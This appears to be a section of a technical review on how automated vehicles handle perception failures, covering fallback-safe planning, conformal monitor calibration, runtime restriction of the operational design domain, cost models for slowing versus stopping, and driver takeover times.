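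### A recovery plan ready in advance

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, prepare for a complete loss of perception. Model predictive control (MPC) is the general name for planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first command and planning again. Their version calculates two plans at each step. The normal plan relies on perception, while the fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without it, such as the vehicle's own speed. The planner must satisfy

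$$\mathcal R_k\subseteq\mathcal X\ \text{ for } k\le T,\qquad \mathcal R_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal X_R,\qquad u^F_0=u_0$$

$\mathcal R_k$ contains every state the vehicle could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback, given the largest perception error the designers tolerate and disturbances such as wind. All these states must be in the permitted set $\mathcal X$, and the fallback must end in a recovery set $\mathcal X_R$, where the vehicle can remain safe without perception. Both plans start with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the vehicle has already completed the first step of the fallback and only has to continue with it.

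In one simulation, planning for a camera failure changed how a drone flew before any failure occurred. The drone had to cross a busy road and be able to land safely at any moment if its camera failed. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only after finding a plan that also let it land on the far side. A comparison planner that calculated a fallback only after the failure brought the drone down on the road. The test assumed a perfect failure monitor. Similarly, a car would enter a tunnel without a hard shoulder only if it could get through or stop safely after losing its cameras.

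The second test, which included an imperfect monitor, simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a neural network estimated its position from camera images. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the aircraft encountered rain, snow and darkness. The monitor compressed and rebuilt each image, as in the method Czarnecki and Salay mention for spotting unfamiliar images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the fallback started, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. False alarms were close to zero even when the permitted rate of missed failures was as low as 5%.

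The calibration also avoids the problem that successive images are not independent. Sinha and colleagues take a single value from each run, the monitor's score at the moment when the perception error first exceeds its tolerance. Separate runs are independent, so the usual argument for conformal prediction applies. If $m$ calibration runs contain a perception failure, the chance that the monitor misses a new one is at most

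$$\delta+\frac{1}{m+1}$$

where $\delta$ is a setting of the monitor. To get below 5% in total, the manufacturer needs at least 20 runs with a failure, and to get below 0.1% it needs at least 1,000. The guarantee weakens if the conditions in use differ from those in the calibration runs.

Once the fallback has started, the aircraft cannot return to normal operation, and allowing this is left to future work. In patchy fog, a car using this method would stop at the first alarm and stay there. The recovery set is also harder to define for a car. An aircraft stopped on a runway in the simulation was safe because nothing else was moving there, but a car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. A car that has lost perception cannot steer to the hard shoulder unless it has stored the layout of the road ahead and has evidence that the way is clear.

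### Giving a learned driver the warning signal

The previous methods need probabilities or error bounds. A simpler option is to pass the monitor's signal to the decision-making software, which then chooses a response. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns the disagreement among detectors into a risk value that feeds into planning. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is the engineering term for safety from hazards that arise without a fault. If three of five detectors report a pedestrian and two report nothing, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. As with the racing car, the entropy does not reflect how dangerous a mistake would be, so a planner would have to combine it with a measure of that danger.

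*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a learned driver benefits from such a signal. The researchers trained driving software with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect points. In CARLA, the software drove along a straight 150 m road behind two vehicles that braked periodically. It could only accelerate or brake, and it received a coarse picture of the road from above. For short periods, the researchers deleted one or more vehicles from this picture.

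One version, trained only with correct pictures, finished 85% of its runs when the pictures were correct and none when vehicles were randomly deleted from them. A second version was trained with these deletions but received no warning of them. A third was trained the same way but also received an exact signal showing which vehicles were missing. The table shows the results for the second and third versions with random deletions, over 60 runs each.

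| | No signal | Exact signal |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the route | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance covered | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of time braking | 70% | 57% |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a run | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |

The informed software's shorter runs are weak evidence that it drives faster, because it finished fewer runs and the average length includes runs that ended early in a collision. According to the abstract, it generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. The software did adapt to some extent, and in one run it closed the gap when the signal indicated that the vehicles ahead were visible again.

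The result does not show that the information was harmful, because software that made the best use of the signal could ignore it and so never do worse than without it. The informed version also scored about 16% fewer points by its own measure, though this was within the variation between runs, so training had probably not found a good way of using the signal. The study compares one trained version of each kind, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different drivers from the same set-up. The rewards may also have encouraged speed. The software lost 50 points for a collision, as many as it earned for 10 to 17 m of progress, although it also lost the bonus for finishing and the points for the rest of the route. In practice, a monitor would give a much poorer signal, since it can rarely identify which vehicle is missing.

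The same question arises for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into steering or a trajectory. These models do not have to produce a list of objects with probabilities, so a chance constraint or a branch for each hypothesis may lack the inputs it needs. Reuter and colleagues argue that such systems should also report their current capabilities in an interpretable form, so that engineers can trace their decisions. A separate fallback plan would be easier to add, because it does not depend on how the normal driving software works. None of the experiments in this section tested an end-to-end model, and the results for small learned drivers and simulated aircraft are weak evidence of how one would respond to an uncertainty signal.

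### When the probabilities are wrong

A planner that weighs uncertainty can do more harm than a fixed rule if its probabilities are wrong. If the software estimates a 0.01% chance that a dark shape is a crate, when such shapes are crates 1% of the time, a planner that minimises average loss drives on and hits a crate in one of every 100 encounters. A rule that slowed the car for every dark shape would avoid these collisions.

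One remedy is to use an upper bound on the probability instead of the estimate. As with the friction limit of one in a million, this takes a lot of data when events are rare. A bound of one in 400,000 at 99% confidence would need about 1.8 million independent examples, none containing a crate.

Contingency planning depends less on exact probabilities, because every branch has to be safe however unlikely its hypothesis. The probabilities only affect how comfortable or fast each branch is, but the planner still has to decide which hypotheses get a branch. As an illustration, Zheng and colleagues suggest treating a question about another driver's intention as settled once one answer has a probability above 95%, and note that this relies on a calibrated estimate. In the example, a wrong estimate of 96% for the tar would remove the crate's branch, leaving the car unprotected if the object is a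 crate.

Sinha and colleagues make no assumption about how well the monitor's score tracks the real error. If the score is poor, the calibration sets a more sensitive alarm, so the vehicle makes more unnecessary stops, but the limit on missed failures still applies. The limit holds only if the calibration runs resemble the conditions on the road.

### Errors that persist over time

Planners often have to add up risk over many time steps. If the chance of a collision is 1% at each of ten steps and the errors are independent, the total is 9.6%. If one error, such as a wrong position for a parked car, persists through all ten steps, the total may be only 1%. Adding the steps gives 10%, which is never too low but may be ten times too high. This caution was visible in the CARLA experiment, where pedestrians left their predicted regions for the next step in 0.015% of cases, compared with the permitted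 0.17%.

A less cautious alternative is to give each calibration run a single score, its largest error over all steps. A margin that covers this score covers the whole run, so the planner does not have to divide the failure probability among the steps.

If conditions change during the drive, the margins can change too. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses margins that respond to recent errors and blocks actions that would bring the vehicle too close to the predicted regions. A POMDP is a planning model for situations that the planner can observe only partly. In the usual form of adaptive conformal prediction, the software updates the failure probability for which it calculates the margin:

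$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta\,(\delta-e_t)$$

The target failure rate is $\delta$, the step size is $\eta$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02, one failure lowers $\delta_t$ by 1.9 percentage points, which widens the margin, and it takes 19 successes to undo this. Over a long drive, about 5% of margins are too small, but the failures may come in clusters. The method can adjust only to errors that the car detects, so it cannot adjust for pedestrians the car never detects. More recent work, including *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), also builds conformal margins into motion planners.

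Persistent errors also affect contingency planning. If a classifier mistakes the crate for tar in every frame, additional frames only increase the car's confidence in the wrong branch.

### Planners that freeze

The further ahead a planner predicts, the less certain its predictions become. Eventually the regions that pedestrians might occupy cover the whole road, and the planner finds no permissible path. Researchers call this the *frozen robot problem*. In the CARLA experiment, a planner that had to fix the complete route at the start found no solution.

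Suppose the margin around a pedestrian grows by 0.4 m for each second of prediction. A car at 50 km/h is 60 m away from a person standing 1.5 m to the side of its path. It would pass the person in 4.3 seconds, when the margin would be 1.7 m, so a planner that had to commit now would stop. But the car needs only 19 m to brake, so it can drive on and delay the decision to stop until it is 1.4 seconds away. By then the margin has shrunk to 0.6 m, and the car can pass.

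Frequent replanning solves the problem only if there is enough room. If the person stands 0.5 m from the path, the car stops perhaps 5 m before them. To get past, it has to cover about 10 m from a standstill, which takes 3.2 seconds at 2 m/s². For a pass that long, it needs a margin of 1.3 m. With such extreme caution, the car stays stopped even if the person steps back to 1 m, although it would have passed the same person without stopping if it had already been moving.

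Lindemann and colleagues compared continuous replanning with a fixed plan in a simpler simulation of a robot avoiding three pedestrians. Replanning reduced the average penalty, which rose with speed and distance, from 414 to 367. They also warn that a vehicle that plans too short a distance ahead may reach a position where no permissible plan is left.

The learned drivers also froze. When the researchers deleted all other vehicles from the picture, the version without an uncertainty signal braked 95% of the time and covered 46 m in 7,415 of the 7,500 permitted steps. The version with the signal covered 80 m, so the uncertainty information helped against freezing, but this version still rarely finished the route.

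A planner can also account for how people react to the car. Pedestrians often make way for a car that moves slowly towards them, and a planner that predicts this will find a path where one that ignores it will not. However, such behaviour is hard to model, and the guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues requires that the car does not influence the pedestrians. Other planners treat gaining information as a benefit. At a junction where the view is blocked, for example, creeping forward by one metre may improve the view when waiting may never do so.

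### Computing time

The number of combinations of hypotheses quickly grows too large to compute a separate branch for each. With two hypotheses per object, three uncertain objects give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. If the hypotheses can also change during the plan, the number of branches multiplies again at each step.

Planners reduce this by branching only during the first few steps or by including only the most relevant futures. Hypotheses that require the same response can share a branch. For example, if several possible obstacles lie in a line in the car's lane, a plan that can stop before the first will also stop before the others. Planners can also split the problem into parts that several processors solve in parallel and then reconcile, though Zheng and colleagues note that the speed of this method depends on the structure of the problem and how engineers tune the method.

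Conformal margins add little to the computing time, because the software calculates them before the drive and the planner only adds a number to each distance. Even so, the planner in the CARLA experiment ran only twice a second. At that rate, a car travels 7 m between plans at 50 km/h and 18 m at 130 km/h.

The planner may also run out of time in crowded scenes, where a good plan matters most. If every plan includes a branch that ends in a safe stop, the car can follow that branch until the next plan is ready, as long as the hypotheses in the last plan still cover what is on the road.

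## Restricting roads, weather and manoeuvres while driving

A planner works out the car's next few seconds of driving, but some losses of perception last for the rest of the journey. If dirt covers a car's side cameras, the same uncertainty recurs at every junction and lane change until someone cleans the cameras. The car can then rule out the affected manoeuvres and choose a route that avoids them, which in effect shrinks its ODD while driving.

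In 2018, researchers at the University of Waterloo proposed restricting a car's operational design domain (ODD) while it drives. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes a car that keeps a description of its ODD in software and updates it to match the capabilities that still work. The group calls the reduced ODD a *restricted operational domain*. Brettin, Salem and colleagues repeat the group's example of a sensor fault that shortens the detection range in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The car can still drive, and may finish its journey, but only within the restricted domain.

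### From a lost capability to a restriction

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the Waterloo design, in which health monitors check the car's components and report to a manager that works out the current restrictions. A domain monitor then checks whether the car is operating within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

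Colwell designed the approach for system failures, which do not include fog. To cover fog, a perception monitor also has to send its output to the manager, and the restrictions have to follow an estimate that can change from one minute to the next.

The manager also needs a rule that links each capability to a restriction. One way to derive it is to calculate how far away the car must detect other vehicles for each manoeuvre. In this hypothetical example, dirt has cut the detection range at the sides and rear to 45 m, while the forward range is still 150 m. The calculation assumes that other drivers do not brake. An unprotected turn crosses traffic that is not stopped by a traffic light.

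| Manoeuvre | Range needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane at 100 km/h | 91 m ahead | allowed |
| Change lanes in 6 s, with traffic 30 km/h faster in the next lane | 50 m behind | forbidden |
| Unprotected turn in 5 s, crossing traffic at 50 km/h | 69 m to the side | forbidden |
| Unprotected turn in 5 s, crossing traffic at 30 km/h | 42 m to the side | allowed |

The last two rows differ only in the speed of the crossing traffic, so banning all unprotected turns would be stricter than necessary on a 30 km/h street. But relying on the speed limit would be too lax, because a driver doing 40 km/h there covers 56 m in the same five seconds.

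When weak forward perception reduces the range to 60 m, the car can drive at most about 80 km/h on a dry road, as in the fog scene. If the manufacturer also decides that the car may not be much slower than surrounding traffic, this limit rules out motorways and fast country roads.

Restrictions can also interact. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, considers a car with weakened brakes and suggests lowering its top speed or lengthening its distance to others. If braking drops from 5 to 2.5 m/s² in clear weather, with a range of 150 m, the stopping formula gives a limit of 94 km/h. Fog with normal brakes gives a limit of 80 km/h. If a manager applied the lower of the two limits to a car with both problems, the car could drive at 80 km/h and would hit a stationary lorry at 57 km/h. The correct limit for both problems together is 58 km/h.

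A table of all combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since twelve capabilities that can each be sound or weak already give 4,096 entries. Nolte and colleagues instead use graphs that record which capabilities a driving skill depends on and give each capability a quality value. Changing lanes, for instance, depends on detecting lane markings and vehicles behind. Software can then calculate a restriction from the current values, but it has to do so quickly. In the approach of Mut and colleagues, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the software cannot find a suitable smaller domain.

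*Micro-ODDs* avoid some of this calculation. In this idea from Koopman and colleagues, summarised by Brettin and colleagues, engineers divide the ODD in advance into small pieces, such as driving on an icy road, and give each piece its own driving behaviour. The car then switches between pieces the engineers have already examined.

### When the car is already outside

To check whether it is inside its domain, the car needs a description that software can evaluate. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticises the Waterloo group for defining the check in terms of a "situation" without saying what that is. He writes an ODD as a list of conditions on measurable attributes. His example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h:

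$$(\text{road}=\text{motorway})\ \wedge\ (\text{pedestrian}=\text{false})\ \wedge\ (\text{speed}<60\ \text{km/h})$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula defines a slightly different domain from the wording, because it excludes exactly 60 km/h, which the wording permits. Each condition is true or false at a particular time and place, so software can also check stretches of road that the car has not reached yet. But some of the values come from perception. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software still evaluates the second condition as true and treats the car as inside its domain.

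When the ODD shrinks during a drive, the car may end up outside it. According to Brettin and colleagues, the standard ISO 34503 requires a vehicle at the border of its ODD to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. If a range of 60 m rules out motorways, a car that enters the fog on a motorway would have to stop there or hand over. The manufacturer can avoid this by including a way out in the restricted ODD, such as allowing the car to continue to the next exit at no more than 80 km/h. If the exit is 4 km ahead, this takes three minutes at 80 km/h.

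A car in the middle lane also has to change lanes to reach the exit, which the fog may already have ruled out. The car should therefore move to the slow lane while its side and rear view is still good enough, and give up lane changes only after that. A criterion that Brettin and colleagues developed for remotely operated vehicles leads to the same order. They include a condition in the domain only if the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre under it. If stopping safely requires reaching the hard shoulder, the domain has to exclude the middle lane before it excludes lane changes.

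Colwell built a proof of concept and reported that it brought the university's research vehicle closer to Level 4. Nolte and colleagues note that the Waterloo group left connecting the monitoring results to the driving algorithms for future work. This is a serious gap because a supervisor can block a forbidden lane change, but a planner without information about the restriction will keep proposing it until the car has missed its exit. If the planner receives the restriction early, it can choose a different exit or route.

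Nolte and colleagues want the car to adapt its tactical decisions in this way and also to have a separate, faster fallback. Tactical decisions can take seconds, and at 130 km/h a car covers 72 m in two seconds.

### Estimating the risk of the current situation

Fixed restrictions must be set for the worst-case surroundings. In the table, the lane change needs a range of 50 m and the car has 45 m, so the rule forbids it even on an empty road at night. The chance that a vehicle is in the missing 5 m is about 5% if the next lane has one vehicle per 100 m, and about 0.5% if it has one per kilometre.

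In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) propose software that uses such knowledge while the car drives. It relies on a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives the probability of each effect given its causes. Reich and Wellstein published an open-source version in 2021. This version identifies the type of situation, uses the network to predict what other road users intend, generates a range of trajectories for them and calculates the risk. It can raise the risk estimate before other road users change how they move, because it takes into account the reasons they might do so.

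Suppose the car ahead is approaching a crosswalk. In this invented example, it brakes hard in 20% of cases if a pedestrian is waiting and in 1% if nobody is. In fog, the camera software gives a 30% chance that someone is waiting, so the chance of hard braking is

$$0.3\cdot 20\%+0.7\cdot 1\%=6.7\%$$

On a clear day, with a 1% chance that someone is waiting, the figure is 1.2%. The automated car would therefore leave a longer gap near the crosswalk in fog, but would not need to on the clear day or on a foggy stretch without a crosswalk.

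The network also works in the other direction, using other drivers' behaviour to infer that there may be a pedestrian whom the camera cannot make out. If the car ahead brakes hard, the probability that a pedestrian is waiting rises from 30% to 90%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities in the network, and Reich and Trapp only outline how engineers would build and verify a network for each ODD. Reich and Wellstein demonstrated their software in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front brakes. This demonstration does not establish how well the method would work for lane changes or turns with weak perception on real roads.

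### A cage with a remote driver

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) combine monitoring in the vehicle with a person in a control centre. They developed the system for an automated parcel van that follows a postman on his round. The onboard part, the *cage*, uses lidar to check for obstacles in a zone around the vehicle. The zone's size and shape depend on speed and steering angle. The cage also checks that camera images are sharp enough. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

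The remote driver then checks the sensor data and decides what happens next. Besides the emergency stop, the system has modes for full automation, limited automation, remote driving and driving by a person in the vehicle. In the main example, the van stops because the road narrows and obstacles lie within its zone. The remote driver switches it to limited automation, and it gets through by driving more slowly with a smaller zone. The smaller zone is reasonable because a slower vehicle needs less distance to stop. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², a vehicle needs 5.1 m to brake from 20 km/h but only 1.3 m from 10 km/h.

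Limited automation is a graded response, but here it follows a binary one and needs a person's approval. Aniculaesei and colleagues justify this by arguing that the safety criteria are weaker in that mode, so the remote driver must oversee it. A control centre can supervise several vans, but if fog stopped them all at once, each would have to wait its turn for approval.

In limited tests, a model car drove scenes from the delivery round on an indoor track, and a full-size vehicle drove towards a stationary obstacle on a test track at about 5 to 20 km/h. The researchers adjusted the settings until the full-size vehicle always stopped at least 1 m away. They tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens. They did not report how often the checks missed a problem, and they left moving obstacles to future work.

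If the mobile connection fails while a remote driver is steering the vehicle outside its own domain, such as through roadworks, the automated system may not be able to take over. In earlier simulations, Brettin and some of his colleagues found that simply braking in a straight line can be unsafe on an urban road when another vehicle follows. They therefore permit remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own. A new German regulation permits remote driving, unlike the EU rules for driverless vehicles.

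### Changing the route

When a restriction affects roads or turns, the navigation software can delete them from its road network and search for a route again. Brettin and colleagues report that Neumeier and Facchi did something similar for remotely driven vehicles. Their planner uses only roads with a good enough mobile network and adjusts the vehicle's speed to the connection quality.

A car with weak side cameras might take a route on which traffic lights stop crossing traffic at every turn. This may add a few minutes to the trip. If every route includes a forbidden turn, the car can only drive to a suitable stopping place that it can reach without making one.

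The route search also has to continue past the destination. A housing estate may have a traffic light where cars turn in but only an unprotected turn as the exit. A car with weak side cameras could drop off its passenger there and then be unable to leave. The software should therefore treat a road as open only if a permitted route leads from it to a place where the car can wait or where someone can clean its cameras.

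### Restoring capabilities

Each restriction needs a rule for when to lift it. Using separate thresholds to impose and lift a restriction stops the car from switching back and forth, but it does not show that the capability has returned. Nolte and colleagues mention a suggestion by Koopman and colleagues that vehicles occasionally perform "self-characterization" manoeuvres to check what they can still do. For example, a car whose braking has been weak could later brake firmly on an empty stretch of road and measure the result.

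Detection range is much harder to check on the road. To show with 99% confidence that it misses at most 1% of objects at a given distance, a car would need 459 independent detections without a miss. If it used mapped road signs spaced 500 m apart, this would take about 230 km and would test its detection of signs, not pedestrians. In practice, the car has to rely on the monitor's score returning to a level at which engineers have already measured the miss rate.

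The evidence needed to lift a restriction also depends on its cause. When fog lifts, a steady improvement in the score may be enough. A misaligned camera can deliver sharp images and still report wrong positions, so someone should check it before the car changes lanes again. The parcel van has the strictest rule, returning to full automation after an emergency stop only if a person requests it. A less strict rule could first raise the speed limit in the current lane and permit lane changes later.

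### Restricting a whole fleet

An operator can restrict its vehicles before they reach bad weather. *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, a patent, describes a method that evaluates a driving system on a proposed map under a range of environmental conditions and keeps the combinations in which the risk stays within bounds. The method can update the result as new data arrives. An operator could then limit its service without suspending it, for example by keeping vehicles off roads with an 80 km/h limit in heavy rain while still allowing them on 50 km/h streets. The patent is not evidence that any fleet works this way.

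If journeys last up to 25 minutes, the operator must also stop accepting trips on the affected roads at least 25 minutes before the rain arrives, or some vehicles will be caught in it.

Vehicles can also warn each other, but their false alarms spread to the whole fleet. If 300 cars each drive 20 hours a day and raise one false fog alarm per 1,000 hours, the operator receives six false alarms a day. The operator could require reports from two cars at the same place before closing a road. This filters out random errors, but not errors caused by low sun that dazzles every car on the same road at the same hour.

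### Inputs that the map does not cover

Most of these methods need someone to list the relevant conditions in advance, which is difficult for unfamiliar objects. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that completely defining the operating context could be intractable in an open and complex environment. For example, a car approaching a mattress on a motorway at 50 km/h satisfies all three of Shakeri's conditions.

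The manufacturer could add a default entry that makes the car stop for anything unlisted. This would bring back a binary response, and the car would stop often if its out-of-distribution monitor reacted to every oddly painted lorry.

A better option is to restrict the car according to what it can still do, whatever caused the limitation. If soap foam on the road shortens the distance over which lidar confirms free space, the car's speed limit can fall even if no one planned for foam. This works only if the problem reduces a measured capability, and a mattress on the road may not change the measured range.

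The car can also respond to an unfamiliar object without identifying it. In *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki suggests broader classes, such as "vulnerable road user" for something that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the planner can choose a response that suits both. His group's vehicle also had a second perception path that detected static obstacles with lidar and without machine learning. This path can register a mattress as an obstacle, but it may also stop the car for something harmless, which Czarnecki calls the "plastic bag" problem.

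The original cage concept included a monitor that checks whether engineers tested the current situation during development and records it if they did not. Aniculaesei and colleagues had not yet built this monitor for the parcel van. Its records would let engineers add missing entries over time and estimate how many remain. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the share of recorded cases whose kind has occurred only once. If 40 of 2,000 recorded warnings were each the only one of their kind, about 2% of future warnings would be of a kind new to the fleet. The estimate leaves out situations that raised no warning, and it holds only while the fleet keeps driving on the same roads in similar weather.

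## Choosing between slowing, stopping and handing over

A car that receives a perception warning can carry on, slow down, stop or ask a driver to take over. Each choice has drawbacks, and the best one depends mainly on how likely the warning is to be true.

### A simple cost model

Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is true, meaning that the car would get into trouble if it carried on unchanged. $H$ is the average harm in that case. Stopping costs $S$, which covers the delay and the danger that a stationary car creates for the traffic behind it. Slowing costs $c$ and leaves a fraction $k$ of the harm. The expected costs are

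$$\text{carry on: } pH\qquad\text{slow: } c+kpH\qquad\text{stop: } S$$

The car pays $c$ or $S$ even if the warning is false. Slowing is the cheapest choice if

$$\frac{c}{H(1-k)}<p<\frac{S-c}{Hk}$$

The car should carry on below this range and stop above it. The range exists only if $c<S(1-k)$. Otherwise, slowing is not the best choice at any probability.

With the illustrative values $H$ = 100, $S$ = 5, $k$ = 0.3 and $c$ = 1, slowing is best between about 1.4% and 13%.

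| Probability that the warning is true | Carry on | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.15 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 5 |

At 5%, carrying on and stopping have the same expected loss, and slowing halves it. Slowing therefore helps most when the other two options are about equally bad.

A car can also slow by different amounts. In the next table, also illustrative, slowing more carries a higher penalty but prevents more of the harm.

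| Response | Cost $c$ | Harm left $k$ | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100% | below 1% |
| Slow slightly | 0.3 | 70% | 1% to 1.75% |
| Slow clearly | 1 | 30% | 1.75% to 7.5% |
| Crawl | 2.5 | 10% | 7.5% to 25% |
| Stop | 5 | 0% | above 25% |

Using three strengths of slowing instead of one widens the graded range from 1.4–13% to 1–25%. The exact limits between neighbouring strengths also matter less, because near a limit both responses lead to nearly the same loss. If the car mistakes a 7% warning for an 8% one, it crawls instead of slowing clearly and loses almost nothing.

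### How likely a warning is to be true

A monitor that catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless scenes sounds reliable. But if only one scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, Bayes' rule gives

$$p=\frac{0.001\cdot 0.95}{0.001\cdot 0.95+0.999\cdot 0.02}\approx 4.5\%$$

In 100,000 scenes containing 100 hazards, the monitor catches 95 of the hazards and raises 1,998 false alarms, so about 21 of every 22 warnings are false. With the illustrative losses, the car should slow when it receives a warning.

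Over the 100,000 scenes, the total expected loss is 10,000 if the car ignores the monitor, 10,965 if it stops at every warning, and 5,443 if it slows at every warning. The monitor therefore nearly halves the expected loss for a car that can slow, but a car that can only stop would do better without it.

Making the monitor more sensitive can make its warnings less reliable. If it caught 99% of hazards but raised false alarms in 10% of harmless scenes, only 1% of its warnings would be true, and the car should carry on. The frequency of hazards matters just as much. In dense fog, where perhaps one scene in 50 contains a hazard, 49% of the original monitor's warnings are true, and the car should stop. The car can estimate this frequency from the weather, the type of road and the risk estimates that Reich and Trapp proposed.

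A second warning can justify a stronger response. Suppose a radar monitor has the same error rates as the camera monitor, and their errors are independent. If both raise a warning, the probability of a hazard rises from 4.5% to 69%, and the car should stop. If the radar monitor stays silent, the probability falls to 0.24%, and the car can return to its normal speed. The car could slow after the first warning to gain time to wait for the second.

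This calculation is weakest in its assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. Two monitors that use the same camera may both mistake a shadow for an obstacle. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two warnings raise the probability only to 8%, so the car should still slow. Stopping becomes the better choice only if the second monitor repeats less than about 29% of them. A repeated warning from the same monitor in the next frame is even weaker evidence.

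### How the place and the traffic change the costs

The penalty for stopping, $S$, varies most. A car on a quiet street can pull over at the kerb, so $S$ might be 2 instead of 5. The upper limit for slowing then drops from 13% to 3.3%, and the 4.5% warning justifies a stop. In a motorway lane in fog, other vehicles may hit the stopped car, so $S$ might be 30, and slowing remains the best choice up to 97%.

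Reaching a hard shoulder lowers $S$, so it is worth some risk. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping allow for this during a minimal risk manoeuvre. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than 3 m/s². In a lane change towards a stopping place, the limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the gap that must remain falls from one second of travel to half a second if the car moves towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane. The lane change should normally not begin within the first three seconds of the manoeuvre.

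The penalty for slowing, $c$, depends on the surrounding traffic. If other drivers have already slowed for the fog, the car loses nothing by doing the same. If they are still driving fast, they have to brake or overtake, and $c$ might be 3. The range for slowing then shrinks to between 4.3% and 6.7%, and at $c = 3.5$ it disappears.

The delay from slowing depends on the length of the foggy stretch, and the delay from stopping depends on how long the fog lasts. Driving at 80 km/h instead of 130 km/h takes an extra 17 seconds per kilometre, which is 5 seconds for a fog patch of 300 m and almost nine minutes for 30 km. Stopping causes a far longer delay if the fog lasts for hours, because a driverless car has to wait until it clears. In long-lasting fog, a different route is usually better than slowing. A detour that adds ten minutes to the normal journey in clear conditions saves time if more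 than about 35 km of fog lie ahead, though the extent of the fog is often unknown.

More of the harm remains after slowing if the software cannot recognise an object however close the car gets. With $k$ = 0.8 and a cost of slowing of 1, there is no longer a range in which slowing is the best choice. If slowing has a cost of 0.5, for instance because the road behind the car is empty, it is best between 2.5% and 5.6%.

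These harms have no natural unit, so a manufacturer has to decide how many delayed passengers are as bad as one injury. The people who benefit from a shorter trip are not always the ones at risk. The limits depend only on the ratios between the harms, so the manufacturer only needs to decide, for example, that a crash is 20 times as bad as a stop.

### What a handover adds

A handover brings in a person who may see what the software cannot detect, but the driver needs time to take over, and the car has to drive safely until then. Regulation No. 157 normally makes the car wait ten seconds for the driver before it may begin to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in that time, more than twice the 150 m forward detection range required for that speed.

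Drivers often need several seconds to take over, and some need much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to take over in situations that were not urgent. The median time was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used urgent situations, in which people react faster.

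| Time after the request | Event | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | Average takeover in the 129 studies | 98 m |
| 4.2 s | Car reaches an object first detected at 150 m | 150 m |
| 4.6 s | Median takeover without another task | 165 m |
| 6.1 s | Median takeover after reading | 219 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of a stop | 361 m |
| 19 s | Standstill after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

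A handover therefore cannot deal with an obstacle that the car has just detected, so the software has to brake while the request is running. These times also run only until drivers take the wheel or the pedals. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering.

Slowing during the request shortens the distances. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² from 130 km/h to 80 km/h and then holds that speed, it covers 270 m in the ten seconds instead of 361 m. Before the driver has to act, the car has also reached a speed that suits a detection range of 60 m. If the driver does not respond, the car needs another 62 m to stop.

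The rules are stricter for events that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the permitted road. The request must come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, that is at least 524 m before the event. This rule applies to a fog bank only if the car has learned of it in advance. Otherwise, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the fog.

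The driver also has to be fit to respond. The system must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then requests a handover. A driver who falls asleep right after a blink could be asleep for 45 seconds before the request begins and 55 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds.

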